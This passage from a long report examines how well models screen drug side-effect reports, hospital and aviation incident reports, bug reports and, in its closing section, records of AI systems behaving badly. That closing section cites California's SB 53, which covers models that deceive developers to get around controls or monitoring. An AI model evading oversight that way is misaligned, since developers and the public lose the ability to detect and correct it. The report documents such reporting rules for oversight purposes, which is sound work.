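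None of these studies tested rotating staff through unfiltered work. Rotation would let staff see the kinds of reports the model removes, and their decisions would give a fresh check on its recall. But relevant items are rarer in an unfiltered stream than in the queue the model keeps, so the low-prevalence effect could make staff less reliable there. Staff may also lose motivation, since Beck and colleagues cite research in which people became more bored and less motivated when they returned to working alone after using AI.

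## Screening reports of side effects from medicines

In drug safety, a relevant report often looks unremarkable until others like it arrive. If a pharmacist writes that a woman's skin turned yellow after she started a new blood pressure tablet, neither a person nor a model can tell from that letter alone whether the tablet injured her liver. The letter becomes important when a second and a third patient develop the same problem, so safety staff must still be able to find it then.

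### How a case report reaches a regulator

Patients, doctors and pharmacists can report a suspected side effect to their national regulator or to the company that sells the medicine. Companies forward the reports they receive and also search medical journals for published cases. National authorities share their reports through VigiBase, the global database of the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO started the programme behind it in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

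According to CIOMS, an international council founded by the WHO and UNESCO, staff collect each report, decide how urgent it is, enter it in a database, check the entry, assess the case medically and send the report to other databases.

A valid case report needs only four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The pharmacist's letter has all four. Nobody has to show that the medicine caused the reaction. If an element is missing, staff can ask the sender for it, unless the screen has already discarded the report. CIOMS lists drafting such follow-up letters among the early uses of language models.

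A report's urgency depends mainly on whether the reaction is *serious*. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens the patient's life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important medical events can also qualify. *LiSA*, which presents a tool for finding serious side effects in journal articles, stresses that the definition depends on the outcome. A rash that puts someone in hospital is serious, while a painful migraine that passes at home may not be. A model therefore has to find the outcome in the text, but a doctor who writes the report on the first day of the reaction may not know it yet.

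### Finding signals by reading and by counting

Safety specialists find some signals by reading reports. A few detailed ones can be enough, for example if the reaction stopped when patients stopped taking the medicine and came back when they restarted it.

Screening a large database also requires counting reports. Suppose a regulator holds 200 reports about the new blood pressure tablet, and four of them (2%) mention liver injury. Among a million reports about all other medicines, 5,000 (0.5%) mention it. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a *proportional reporting ratio* of 4. The regulator's software might flag any pairing of a medicine and a reaction that has at least three reports and a ratio of at least 2.

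A high ratio doesn't prove that the tablet harms the liver. Doctors may have reported more liver injuries after reading about a case, or the patients may already have had liver disease. Specialists therefore read the individual reports and look for other evidence. CIOMS also describes newer statistical models that factor in where the reports came from, how detailed they are and how soon the reaction began.

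Any screen that removes reports that look irrelevant can hide a side effect, because the software that detects side effects counts those reports too. It compares the share of a medicine's reports that mention a reaction with the share for other medicines. Suppose a tablet has 200 reports, four of them about liver injury, and other medicines have a million, 5,000 of them about liver injury. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, a ratio of 4, and the software flags the tablet. A regulator then decides to keep only reports that a model classifies as serious. The tablet's users are mostly old and ill, so 160 of its reports remain, including all four about liver injury. Among the other medicines, 250,000 reports remain, 4,500 of them about liver injury. The shares are now 2.5% and 1.8%, so the ratio falls to about 1.4 and the software no longer flags the tablet.

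A regulator that deletes a minor report loses part of its comparison group, even if the model classified the report correctly. Abstract screening doesn't have this problem, because a team loses nothing by correctly discarding an irrelevant paper. The regulator can avoid the loss by using the model only to decide which reports people read first and keeping every report in the database.

### How a screen loses a signal

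Suppose four reports of a new side effect exist and the regulator will investigate once it has three. The screen keeps each report with probability r, and its errors are independent. The signal survives if the screen keeps all four reports or loses only one:

P = r⁴ + 4r³(1 − r)

The probability that at least three reports get through is 0.99 with a recall of 95% and 0.65 with a recall of 70%, so at the lower recall the regulator would miss about one signal in three. The next table gives this probability for other numbers of reports.

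| Reports that exist | Recall of 95% | Recall of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 34% |
| 4 | 99% | 65% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 99% |

At 70% recall, detection is as likely after eight reports as it is after four at 95% recall. In the earlier liver injury example, one report arrived and ten people were injured each month, so waiting for eight reports instead of four would mean about 40 more injuries.

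Overall recall can easily hide poor recall on unfamiliar kinds of reaction. Suppose a safety team tests its screen on 1,000 relevant reports, 980 about familiar kinds of reaction and 20 about unfamiliar ones. The screen keeps 936 of the familiar reports and 14 of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall recall is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, but its recall on unfamiliar reactions is only 70%. The team would have to count the unfamiliar reports separately to notice. Even then, the estimate would be imprecise, because 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall between about 46% and 88%.

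The table also assumes that the screen's errors are independent, which is optimistic. If a screen instead always recognized 70% of unfamiliar reactions and never recognized the other 30%, its average recall would still be 70%, but more reports of each reaction would not help. With eight reports of each reaction, it would still lose 30% of the signals, compared with about 1% if its errors were independent.

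CIOMS recommends testing signal detection methods on past safety signals. Well-known side effects make a poorer test because people report them differently. CIOMS also warns that test results will be too optimistic if the training and test data cover the same narrow set of medicines and reactions but the system will later be used on others.

For a language model, the signals must also be newer than its training data to avoid the leakage described earlier. There may be few such signals for a recent model.

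### The Swedish seriousness classifier

The Swedish Medical Products Agency published one of the most detailed tests of a model on real case reports. Its staff assess reports in order of priority, so a serious case that arrives without the "serious" label may wait. Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023), in *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, trained a model to find such cases from the free text and the listed reactions. BERT is an older kind of language model, used here to classify text rather than write it. The agency's privacy rules prohibited sending reports to outside servers, which ruled out the largest models of the time.

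The researchers developed the classifier on 14,985 reports from 2017 to 2020 and then tested it on 3,443 later reports, of which 1,170 were serious. The classifier had a recall of 65.8% and a specificity of 91.3%, so it missed about 400 serious reports and wrongly flagged about 200 others as serious.

Two experienced assessors also judged a separate set of 200 reports, 93 of them serious, from the same text that the model received.

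| Who judged | Serious reports found | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 72 of 93 | 77.4% | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Second assessor | 69 of 93 | 74.2% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Model | 61 of 93 | 65.6% | 89.7% | 78.5% |

The paper's title describes this as "close to human-level performance", which is fair for accuracy. However, the model missed 32 serious reports, while the assessors missed 21 and 24. The model was stricter than either assessor, so a lower cut-off might have narrowed the gap, but it is uncertain by how much because the model tended to give very high or very low scores even when it was wrong.

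Some of these misses may be errors in the labels. If a reporter marks a case as serious, the agency never downgrades it, even when nothing in the text supports the label. In several cases the assessors and the models agreed with each other but not with the database. True recall may therefore be higher than measured for both the assessors and the models.

The test also combined reports that arrived labeled "serious" with reports that assessors upgraded later. The classifier is only useful for the upgraded reports, since the others already get priority, and its recall on the upgraded reports could be quite different from its overall recall.

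Bergman and colleagues argue that such models could help agencies cope with surges of reports. But they left COVID-19 vaccine reports out of the test because the volume of these reports would have distorted the data, so the classifier's performance during the largest surge of that period is unknown. Unfamiliar reactions are most likely when a new product causes the surge.

Bergman and colleagues propose to use the model only to move reports up the queue, and they still want a person to assess every case. A serious report that the model misses waits as long as it would have without the model, or somewhat longer if others move ahead of it. A recall of 66% would be alarming if the agency discarded the reports that the model didn't flag.

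Members of the same team later examined why such classifiers fail. In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) used two methods that estimate how much each part of a text contributed to a decision. All four classifiers seemed to have learned the relevant concepts but ranked them differently. Judging from the misclassified reports, writing style could also affect the result.

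If writing style affects which reports the model misses, the misses will cluster among reports written in similar styles. Suppose the first four patients with a new reaction are all treated at one hospital, where doctors write in a shorthand that the model handles badly. The model might then misjudge all four reports, even if its average recall is high.

### Losing a report without discarding it

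A report can also drop out of a count because software changed it. The AI features of the FDA's new platform include redaction, which can be hard to do correctly. CIOMS gives the example of the letters "AF", which could be a patient's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Software that removes the letters to protect the patient's privacy may delete the reported side effect.

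Data entry carries a similar risk. CIOMS describes a drug company's trial in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, copied details from source documents into database fields, and people checked every extraction. GPT-4 extracted an average of 69.4 details per case, of which people had to correct 2.4, or about 3.5%. The company estimated that using GPT-4 saved about 20 minutes per case, or 39%. Even a few errors matter, because a wrong reaction term can remove a report from the count that would have raised an alarm.

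Language models can also invent text. CIOMS recommends guardrails against this and cites a 2025 paper by Hakim and colleagues on the need for them in drug safety. Software can catch invented medicines and reactions by checking that each one in the model's summary also appears in the original report, but to catch omissions it has to look for each medicine and reaction from the original report in the summary.

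Removing duplicates is even riskier. A patient, a doctor and a company may all report the same case, which makes a reaction look more common than it is. CIOMS describes an unnamed regulator with more than 28 million older reports and about 8,000 new ones a day. The regulator's software compares pairs of reports, groups those that seem to describe the same case, and keeps one from each group for statistical analysis.

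Real duplicates are extremely rare among all possible pairs of reports. If 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a single duplicate, a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a duplicate pair. The software must therefore be very good at rejecting pairs that merely look alike.

A new signal also consists of reports that look alike. Reports about two women in their seventies who develop liver injury three weeks after starting the same tablet may be nearly identical. If the software merges them, the regulator loses a case just as if a screen had discarded it. If there were only four reports in total, the regulator then has no margin for losing another.

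In an early test, the regulator's software found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports, and 95% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. Among reports on other biological products, it found only 13% but made no false matches. Its developers have since improved it, and by July 2025 it had processed more than 30 million older reports. People can check the groups of suspected duplicates when they study a particular set of cases, but there are far too many groups to check them all. According to CIOMS, nobody has examined how removing duplicates affects the detection of signals, and the regulator still lacks a solid plan for checking quality.

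### Judging whether the medicine caused the harm

Specialists also assess whether the medicine probably caused the reaction, partly because the answer determines how quickly a company must report the case. Cherkas and colleagues (2022), whose work CIOMS summarizes, trained a statistical model on 50,000 of a drug company's cases and tested it on 20,000 others. The model identified 90% of the medicine and reaction pairs that medical experts had judged causally related. About 78% of the pairs it flagged matched the experts' judgment.

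One of the model's inputs was whether the medicine's official product information already listed the reaction. A listed side effect is a likely explanation in most cases, but new side effects are not yet listed, so reports of them lack this evidence. The figure may therefore be lower than 90% for the reactions that regulators most want to discover. The researchers also lacked good data for testing the model on medicines and reactions outside the company's database.

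Researchers have since tried general language models on the same task, using reports about COVID-19 vaccines. Experts often disagree about whether a medicine caused a reaction, so the answers used to score any such test are uncertain.

Another study in the CIOMS report used a screen similar to the most harmful one in the liver injury example, which discarded every report in which a second drug could be to blame. The researchers wanted to save specialists the work of dismissing false signals for galcanezumab, a migraine medicine. Their system removed reports that included another medicine whose US product information already listed the reaction, then repeated the count.

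The method dismissed between 13% and 20% of the statistical signals, depending on the medicine used for comparison. For the remaining signals, it reduced the number of reports needing manual review by 15% to 26%. The researchers called the results promising but said the method still needed validation.

Another possible cause doesn't rule out the new medicine, however. Both could have contributed, or the harm could come from taking them together. Suppose two of the four reports of liver injury mention an antibiotic that is known to harm the liver. The system would remove both, leaving two reports, and a regulator that waits for three would not investigate. Setting these reports aside as weaker evidence would still save some work, and specialists could return to them if new cases appeared.

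### What regulators use now

Most of the systems that CIOMS lists as in routine use rely on older statistical methods or small specialized models. They include the Swedish agency's triage of case reports, duplicate detection at the FDA and in VigiBase, and software that ranks possible signals. CIOMS describes much of the other research on AI in drug safety as experimental. It notes that companies may rely largely on commercial software whose workings are unpublished.

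Lareb, the Dutch centre for monitoring side effects, uses a statistical model to search its database for possible signals. It also has software that predicts which scientific articles are relevant to harm during pregnancy. Bergman and colleagues describe another Dutch system, which uses 175 features of a report, such as the patient's age and whether particular words appear, to pick out cases that need thorough clinical review. They also report that French health authorities use fairly simple models to identify side effects in patients' reports and judge how serious they are.

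The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses AI to monitor the literature for EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of case reports. Literature monitoring is closer to true screening than triaging case reports is, because an article that the software wrongly rejects may never become a case report. When CIOMS published its report, several of the EMA's AI tools had no scientific publication of their own, so outsiders could not easily judge their miss rates. The drug company GSK's small test on journal abstracts, described earlier, shows that companies also want to reduce human reading at this stage.

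The US FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", following Executive Order 14434. The new term covers the same technology and doesn't imply that the agency's software has become more capable. Anyone searching the FDA's website for its use of AI needs to try both terms.

The FDA had set out broader ambitions in a 2023 discussion paper, which CIOMS summarizes. It saw potential for AI to process and prioritize case reports, judge how likely it is that the medicine caused the reaction, and determine whether the outcome was serious. Each of these tasks could influence which reports people read, but the paper describes them only as possible uses. The features the FDA has announced for its new platform, redaction and digitization, prepare reports for reading but do not prioritize them.

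In Europe, the EMA's 2024 paper on AI makes the company that holds a medicine's licence responsible for validating any model it uses for drug safety, monitoring the model's performance and documenting the results. The EMA allows more flexibility in drug safety than in some other areas, for instance when AI helps to grade the severity of reports or detect signals.

### How much checking a system needs

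The CIOMS report, published in December 2025, is meant to give regulators and companies a common way to decide how closely people should supervise such systems. A draft drew more than 1,000 comments from 46 organizations (Durand, 2025, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*). The final version does not recommend particular models, because the advice would soon be out of date.

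It presents a risk assessment method from the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance. The method considers how much harm a wrong decision would cause and how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence. The risk is highest when the harm would be great and the decision depends on the model alone.

The Swedish classifier has limited influence while people assess every report, but it would have far more if the agency stopped reading reports that the classifier labelled non-serious.

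CIOMS also considers how likely an error is. It argues that missing some duplicates in a very large database is likely but has little effect on patients. At the other extreme, a regulator could be late to recognize a very serious side effect of a medicine that huge numbers of people take. CIOMS calls this a "black swan" event, which should happen very rarely but could do enormous damage.

Ordinary experience gives an agency almost no information about rare failures that injure many people. Suppose that a screen has a 1 in 500 chance each year of delaying a warning in a way that injures 2,000 people. That averages four extra injuries a year, but the agency would have a 98% chance of going ten years without such a delay. Its staff might then reasonably feel that the system was reliable.

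This complicates another part of the CIOMS advice. The report suggests close human supervision at first and allows organizations to reduce it as the system's routine performance builds confidence. In one of its examples, a drug company began using a translation tool for case reports in 2021. Human translators checked every text, and once fewer than 10% needed corrections, the team began to consider checking only samples.

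Checking a sample is sensible for common errors, since the sample will reveal any increase, but it does little to detect a rare and catastrophic error. Before reducing its checks, a team could at least plant difficult cases among the reports, including reactions that no medicine is yet known to cause. The low-prevalence effect, which CIOMS also mentions, may make the remaining human checks weaker than they appear.

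Cost creates pressure to reduce human involvement. On its web page for *Working Group XIV*, CIOMS warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the human contribution to a system designed to gather the details needed to judge individual cases.

If a model starts to miss serious reports, CIOMS suggests having people reread everything the model classified as non-serious until they understand the problem. They can do this only if the organization has kept those reports and recorded how the model classified them.

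In the Swedish test, the model classified about 2,475 of the 3,443 reports as non-serious, but about 400 of these were labelled serious. Misses this common are easy to notice, since a random sample of 20 of the 2,475 would include at least one about 97% of the time. Rereading all 2,475 at five minutes each would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to cover six months of reports.

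At the regulator that receives 8,000 reports a day, staff would have to reread about 5,750 of them to cover the same share. This would take some 480 hours, the full working day of 60 people. An agency of that size would probably have to start with the reports most likely to contain an overlooked dangerous reaction, such as those about new medicines or with an unknown outcome.

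## Screening incident reports in hospitals and technical operations

Unlike drug safety reports, many incident reports don't have to contain a minimum set of facts. A nurse, mechanic or police officer writes a few sentences at the end of a task, and someone else has to decide how serious the event was or whether the law requires the organization to report it.

### Short texts and disputed scales

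Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, studied incident reports from a radiotherapy department. The median report was 44 words long. One report stated only that staff had used the wrong headrest for one treatment session, which left the patient badly positioned. The severity of this error depends on the body part treated and the patient's total number of sessions, but the report included neither detail.

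Experts often disagree even when they read the same text. Beidler and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 28 employees of the department scored the severity of the same reports. Their agreement was 0.376, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked to find. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), three reviewers marked which kinds of information each of 232 aviation narratives contained. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.86 for technical factors and 0.77 for human factors, but only 0.06 for contributing factors. All three agreed that 220 narratives contained no contributing factor, and only one or two reviewers saw one in each of the other 12. A screen for contributing factors would have almost no reliable answers to test it against.

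### A test based on Minnesota's reporting rules

Minnesota hospitals have 15 working days to report any of the state's 29 reportable events, and must then file an analysis of the causes. Han and colleagues built their benchmark, PSEBench, by breaking these rules into decision cards. Each card lists the conditions that make an event reportable or not, and the facts needed to tell whether those conditions are met. GPT-5.2 then wrote incident narratives to fit the cards, borrowing settings and details from real Japanese incident reports.

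Of the 5,074 resulting cases, 3,455 contain every deciding fact. Another 1,362 leave out at least one, so either verdict is still possible. The remaining 257 give all the facts but fall into a gap or contradiction in the rules, so the right answer is "uncertain". The model under test can question a simulated records system before it answers, within a ten-turn limit. GPT-5.2 plays the records system, which answers only from a fixed list of facts.

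The table shows six of the 15 models that Han and colleagues tested. Its last column gives the F1 score for detecting unclear cases. F1 combines recall and precision, and is low if either is low.

| Model | Correct verdicts, all cases | Recall on reportable events | F1 on unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 97.1% | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 98.7% | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3% | 96.7% | 57.1 |
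| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 95.0% | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.0% | 81.7% | 10.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 51.3% | 96.2% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 missed only 1.3% of the reportable events. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 2.9%, but this figure counts "uncertain" answers on reportable events as misses, even though those events would have been passed to a person. Gemini answered "uncertain" in about 29 cases that had a clear verdict, so a person may still have seen some of the events it missed. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, has high recall because it labels most events reportable. Only 38% of the events it flagged were reportable.

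The published rates imply that about 30% of the cases are reportable, but a hospital's daily log probably contains a far smaller share. If that share were 1%, GPT-5.5 would find about 99 of the 100 reportable events among 10,000 reports and raise roughly 500 false alarms.

The F1 scores don't show how a model labeled the unclear cases it failed to recognize. If it labels them reportable, a person will probably see them, but if it labels them non-reportable, no one may see them.

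| Model | Unclear cases passed to a person | Called reportable | Closed as non-reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 171 | 83 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 168 | 61 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 103 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 186 | 51 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini recognized almost the same number of unclear cases, but Gemini closed 28, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5. A hospital that chose its model by overall accuracy would pick Gemini and never see those 28 events. Han and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, because too many doubtful events marked "reportable" could overwhelm safety managers. That is a real problem, but people can still correct events that were wrongly marked.

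### When models ask for missing facts

In the cases with a missing fact, Gemini asked at least one question 91% of the time, GPT-5.5 84% and GPT-5 74%. GPT-OSS-120B asked in 23%, and MedGemma almost never did. A model that doesn't ask has to guess, because the text is consistent with either verdict. MedGemma got 38% of these cases right, compared with about 92% for Gemini and GPT-5.5.

The best models usually asked only one question, although about half of the card variants Han and colleagues used for these cases withheld two or more facts. When GPT-5.5 asked, it obtained 68% of the withheld facts. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, asked four or more questions in 60% of the cases but obtained only a quarter of the withheld facts.

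The night nurse's infusion pump report, described in the first section, is a case of this kind. The model would need to find out what happened to the patient in intensive care, and in the benchmark it would get an immediate and correct answer. In a real hospital, the answer may be somewhere in a long patient record, or nobody may have written it down yet. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a model can find the information it needs in such records.

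### How far to trust invented reports

Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases together and rated them highly for realism. They agreed with 28 of 30 verdicts on complete cases, 29 of 30 judgements that a fact was missing, and all 30 judgements that the rules were unclear. Two disagreements in 30 is an error rate of about 7%, while GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 2.2% of the complete cases, so the answers may contain more errors than the best models make. A gap of one percentage point between two models therefore means little.

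Han and colleagues' check on the narratives probably inflates measured recall. After GPT-5.2 wrote a narrative, a language model extracted the facts from it, and the researchers kept the narrative only if they matched the intended ones. This prevents wrong labels, but it also removes texts in which a model can't find the deciding fact. In a real log, those are the reports a screen is most likely to miss. The complete narratives also averaged 170 words, almost four times the median length in the radiotherapy department, and Han and colleagues note that real reports can be much messier.

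The benchmark is good evidence that current models can apply complicated reporting rules to a clear account, and that they differ widely in how they handle doubt.

### Moving a model to another hospital

In the radiotherapy study, Beidler and colleagues trained two models on real incident reports from their department at the University of Washington, which held 7,094 reports, 16% of them high-severity. One model was a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and the other was BlueBERT, an older language model trained on medical text. The researchers then tested both on reports that more than 50 facilities worldwide had sent to an International Atomic Energy Agency database.

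They measured how often a model scores a randomly chosen high-severity report above a randomly chosen low-severity one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | Reports from the same department | International reports |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| BlueBERT | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| BlueBERT with further training on international reports | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Both models became almost useless on the international reports, and the word-frequency classifier did worse than guessing. Training BlueBERT further on only about 340 international reports restored most of its performance. A hospital may therefore need only a few hundred labelled reports of its own to adapt a model from elsewhere, but without this extra training the model might barely work.

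Differences in vocabulary and equipment probably explain part of the drop, and differences in labeling may also contribute. The department counted only the top two of its five severity levels as high, while the researchers counted everything above "minor" as high in the international reports. The same event could therefore be labeled high severity in one collection but not in the other, and a model could not classify it correctly in both without learning each collection's definition.

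Even the retrained model missed many severe reports when it was set to flag only a small share. When it flagged 20% of the 115 international test reports, it found 18 of the 39 severe ones. When it flagged 50%, it found 31. The 35 extra reports included 13 severe ones and 22 false alarms, or fewer than two false alarms for each additional severe report. Few safety teams would object to that ratio, but it would be worse where severe reports are rarer.

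Beidler and colleagues also compared the models with staff on 59 reports from the department. Individual employees scored 0.81 and the models between 0.74 and 0.85. But someone had edited these reports for clarity, so the comparison is little evidence of performance on the originals, which were written in haste. Staff could also add text to the department's reports as they learned more about an event. If the models were trained and tested on these fuller versions, they may do worse on a report that has just arrived.

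### Critical bugs rated one level too low

Software teams have a similar problem with bug reports, because they use severity ratings to decide which ones to examine first. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) trained two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 16,000 reports and compared them with CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model. They tested the models on 2,000 separate reports about Eclipse, a programming tool, with roughly equal numbers of critical, major, minor and trivial bugs.

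Llama missed 64% of the critical reports, CodeBERT 53% and Qwen 31%. But Llama had the best average score across the four levels, so a team that chose a model by that score would miss about twice as many critical bugs as it would with Qwen. Qwen labelled bugs critical more often, and about half of the reports it labelled critical were not.

Llama rated most of the critical bugs it missed as major, only one level too low. If people read everything it rated major or critical, they would see 95% of the critical reports but have to read 57% of the whole set. This adds 866 reports to their reading, 293 of them critical. Major bugs are more common in the collection from which the researchers drew their sample, and they estimate that people would have to read about 74% of the reports there. This estimate excludes reports labelled "normal", which make up two thirds of all Eclipse reports.

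The severity labels are also unreliable. Kanatov and colleagues cite research by Tian and colleagues, who found that about half of the duplicate bug reports in three projects had different severity labels despite describing the same problem. Some of the "missed" critical bugs may therefore not have been critical. Kanatov and colleagues did not test newer and larger models, which might do better.

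Without training, Llama and Qwen did far worse, finding only 16% and 13% of the critical reports. The software around them may have contributed, because it recorded a bug as minor if the answer contained none of the four permitted labels. If a model answered only "blocker", Eclipse's term for the most severe bugs, the software would have recorded the bug as minor. The researchers did not keep the original answers, so they can't tell how often this happened.

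Other models err in the opposite direction. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested models on software security flaws, and every model overrated severity more often than it underrated it. A team therefore can't assume that a model's errors will lean toward caution or away from it.

Kanatov and colleagues also built a tool in which a second model, instructed not to disagree, writes a justification for the first model's rating. Since the ratings were wrong for almost half of the test reports, reviewers would often read a confident argument for a wrong answer, which could worsen automation bias. The researchers expect the second model to justify wrong ratings as readily as right ones, but have not tested this.

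### Crash and aircraft reports

A study of road accidents shows most clearly what happens when a model may answer "unknown". In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) gave six recent models 4,194 police narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas, averaging 35 words each. The models had to fill in six details, such as the type of collision and the lighting, and return "unknown" for any that the text didn't establish.

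The six models gave a specific answer for only 25% to 43% of the crash details. Those answers matched the official database 88% to 95% of the time. If every "unknown" went to a person, people would have to fill in more than half of the details. For lighting, all six models answered "unknown" in 99.5% of the crashes. The official record is based on the full crash report, which the models did not see, so a better model would not have solved this problem.

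It is harder to tell whether a crash happened in a road work zone. About 98% did not, and officers seldom note that there was no work zone. The models mostly answered "unknown", while a simple keyword program assumed "no" unless the text mentioned construction. That assumption is nearly always right and saves a lot of reading. But of the roughly 90 work-zone crashes, the program would miss any in which the officer didn't mention the work zone, and a researcher studying work-zone safety needs those.

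The models may also have answered "unknown" too often because they received so many narratives at once. Bharati and colleagues uploaded a whole year of narratives at a time, about 500 on average, and did not test smaller batches. In the experiments described earlier, large batches made some models miss relevant abstracts.

There is less evidence on recent models in aviation. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small Llama model to identify the human errors and conditions behind US accidents. On a test set of about 100 accident narratives, the share in which it identified exactly the right factors rose from 4% to 18%. It outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini on key measures, but with only 18% of its answers fully correct, an analyst could not rely on it to find every accident with a particular cause.

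A test can also be misleading if it uses a report that didn't exist when someone had to make the decision. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, studied 5,792 repairs of cockpit displays. For each repair they had the airline's complaint and a technician's later report, and they trained models to predict which part the workshop replaced. The technician's report raised the score by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than any change of model they tried. A complaint might mention only that a display goes blank, while the technician has already found the faulty part. A team that tested its screening model on technicians' reports would learn little about how well it handles complaints.

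### Asking, passing on or closing

At NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, people screen reports without automatic exclusion. According to the ASRS newsletter, *CALLBACK*, the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and a safety analyst screens each one. Slides from NASA ASRS (2021) describe two expert analysts reading every report within three to five days. An older article by the news outlet InvestigateWest reported that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports, which included contacting the people who wrote them.

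A model that screens incident reports can also request a missing fact, pass the case to a person, or close it. The choice depends partly on what is uncertain. A question may settle the case if a fact is missing, but if the rule itself is unclear, no further fact will help and a person has to decide.

The break-even rule from earlier can be extended to questions. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of being reportable, a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and a false alarm takes an expert five minutes. A question takes a nurse one minute to answer, so it costs a fifth of a false alarm. The average costs, in false alarms, are:

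| What the screen does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Closes the report | 5.0 |
| Passes it to a person | 0.95 |
| Asks, and always gets a decisive answer | 0.2 |
| Asks, gets an answer half the time, and passes the rest to a person | 0.68 |
| Asks, gets an answer half the time, and closes the rest | 2.7 |

Asking a question about a report is the cheapest option if someone answers. But if the software closes reports when nobody replies, asking costs almost three times as much as sending every case straight to a person. Nurses change shifts and forget messages, so a hospital should decide what happens to unanswered questions before it switches the system on.

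Asking also works only if the model notices that something is missing, and GPT-5.5 failed to ask in 16% of such cases. A hospital could avoid relying on the model's judgement by using fact lists like those on the Minnesota decision cards. The software would keep a report open until the model had filled in every deciding fact and shown the passage it came from. The model could still misread a passage, but it could no longer close a report by overlooking a gap. The crash study suggests this rule would keep many reports open, so the list should contain only facts that could change the decision.

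If reports repeatedly omit the same fact, asking for it on the form is easier. *AISA* (2026), a framework for highway construction, scores how much usable safety information an incident narrative contains, in order to improve later reports. A similar check could prompt a nurse to record the patient's condition before the end of the shift, when doing so takes seconds.

Software can also record whether the model looked anything up before it closed a case. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested models on computer security alerts and found that systems often dismissed real attacks when they had retrieved no records. A hospital with limited time to check closed reports could start with those the model closed without any questions or record lookups.

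## Screening records of AI systems behaving badly

A nurse who reports a faulty pump has noticed a problem and decided to write it down, but records of AI systems behaving badly are often made without any such decision. Most are logs that software keeps of every session, good or bad, though some are news stories or reports required by law. The log of one session, called a transcript, contains the user's requests, the model's answers and any actions the model took, such as running a program or deleting a file.

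### News stories, legal reports and logs

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Users submit accounts from journalists, researchers or official investigations, and human editors approve them. An event that nobody outside the company involved noticed will be missing from the database, however well a model screens the submissions.

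Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement.

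Under the Act, this duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries that result from stolen or altered models or from a loss of control, and harm from catastrophic risks. They also include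 some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Which records are relevant therefore depends on the law. A chatbot's advice that leads to one serious injury could be reportable in the EU but not in California, while California may require a report of deception that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Under both laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so it may never start if a screen discards the only transcript that shows the incident.

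Developers' logs are by far the largest of these collections, but outsiders see little of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. OpenAI published six reports with it, covering unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These voluntary reports give examples of what goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

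### Matching new reports to known incidents

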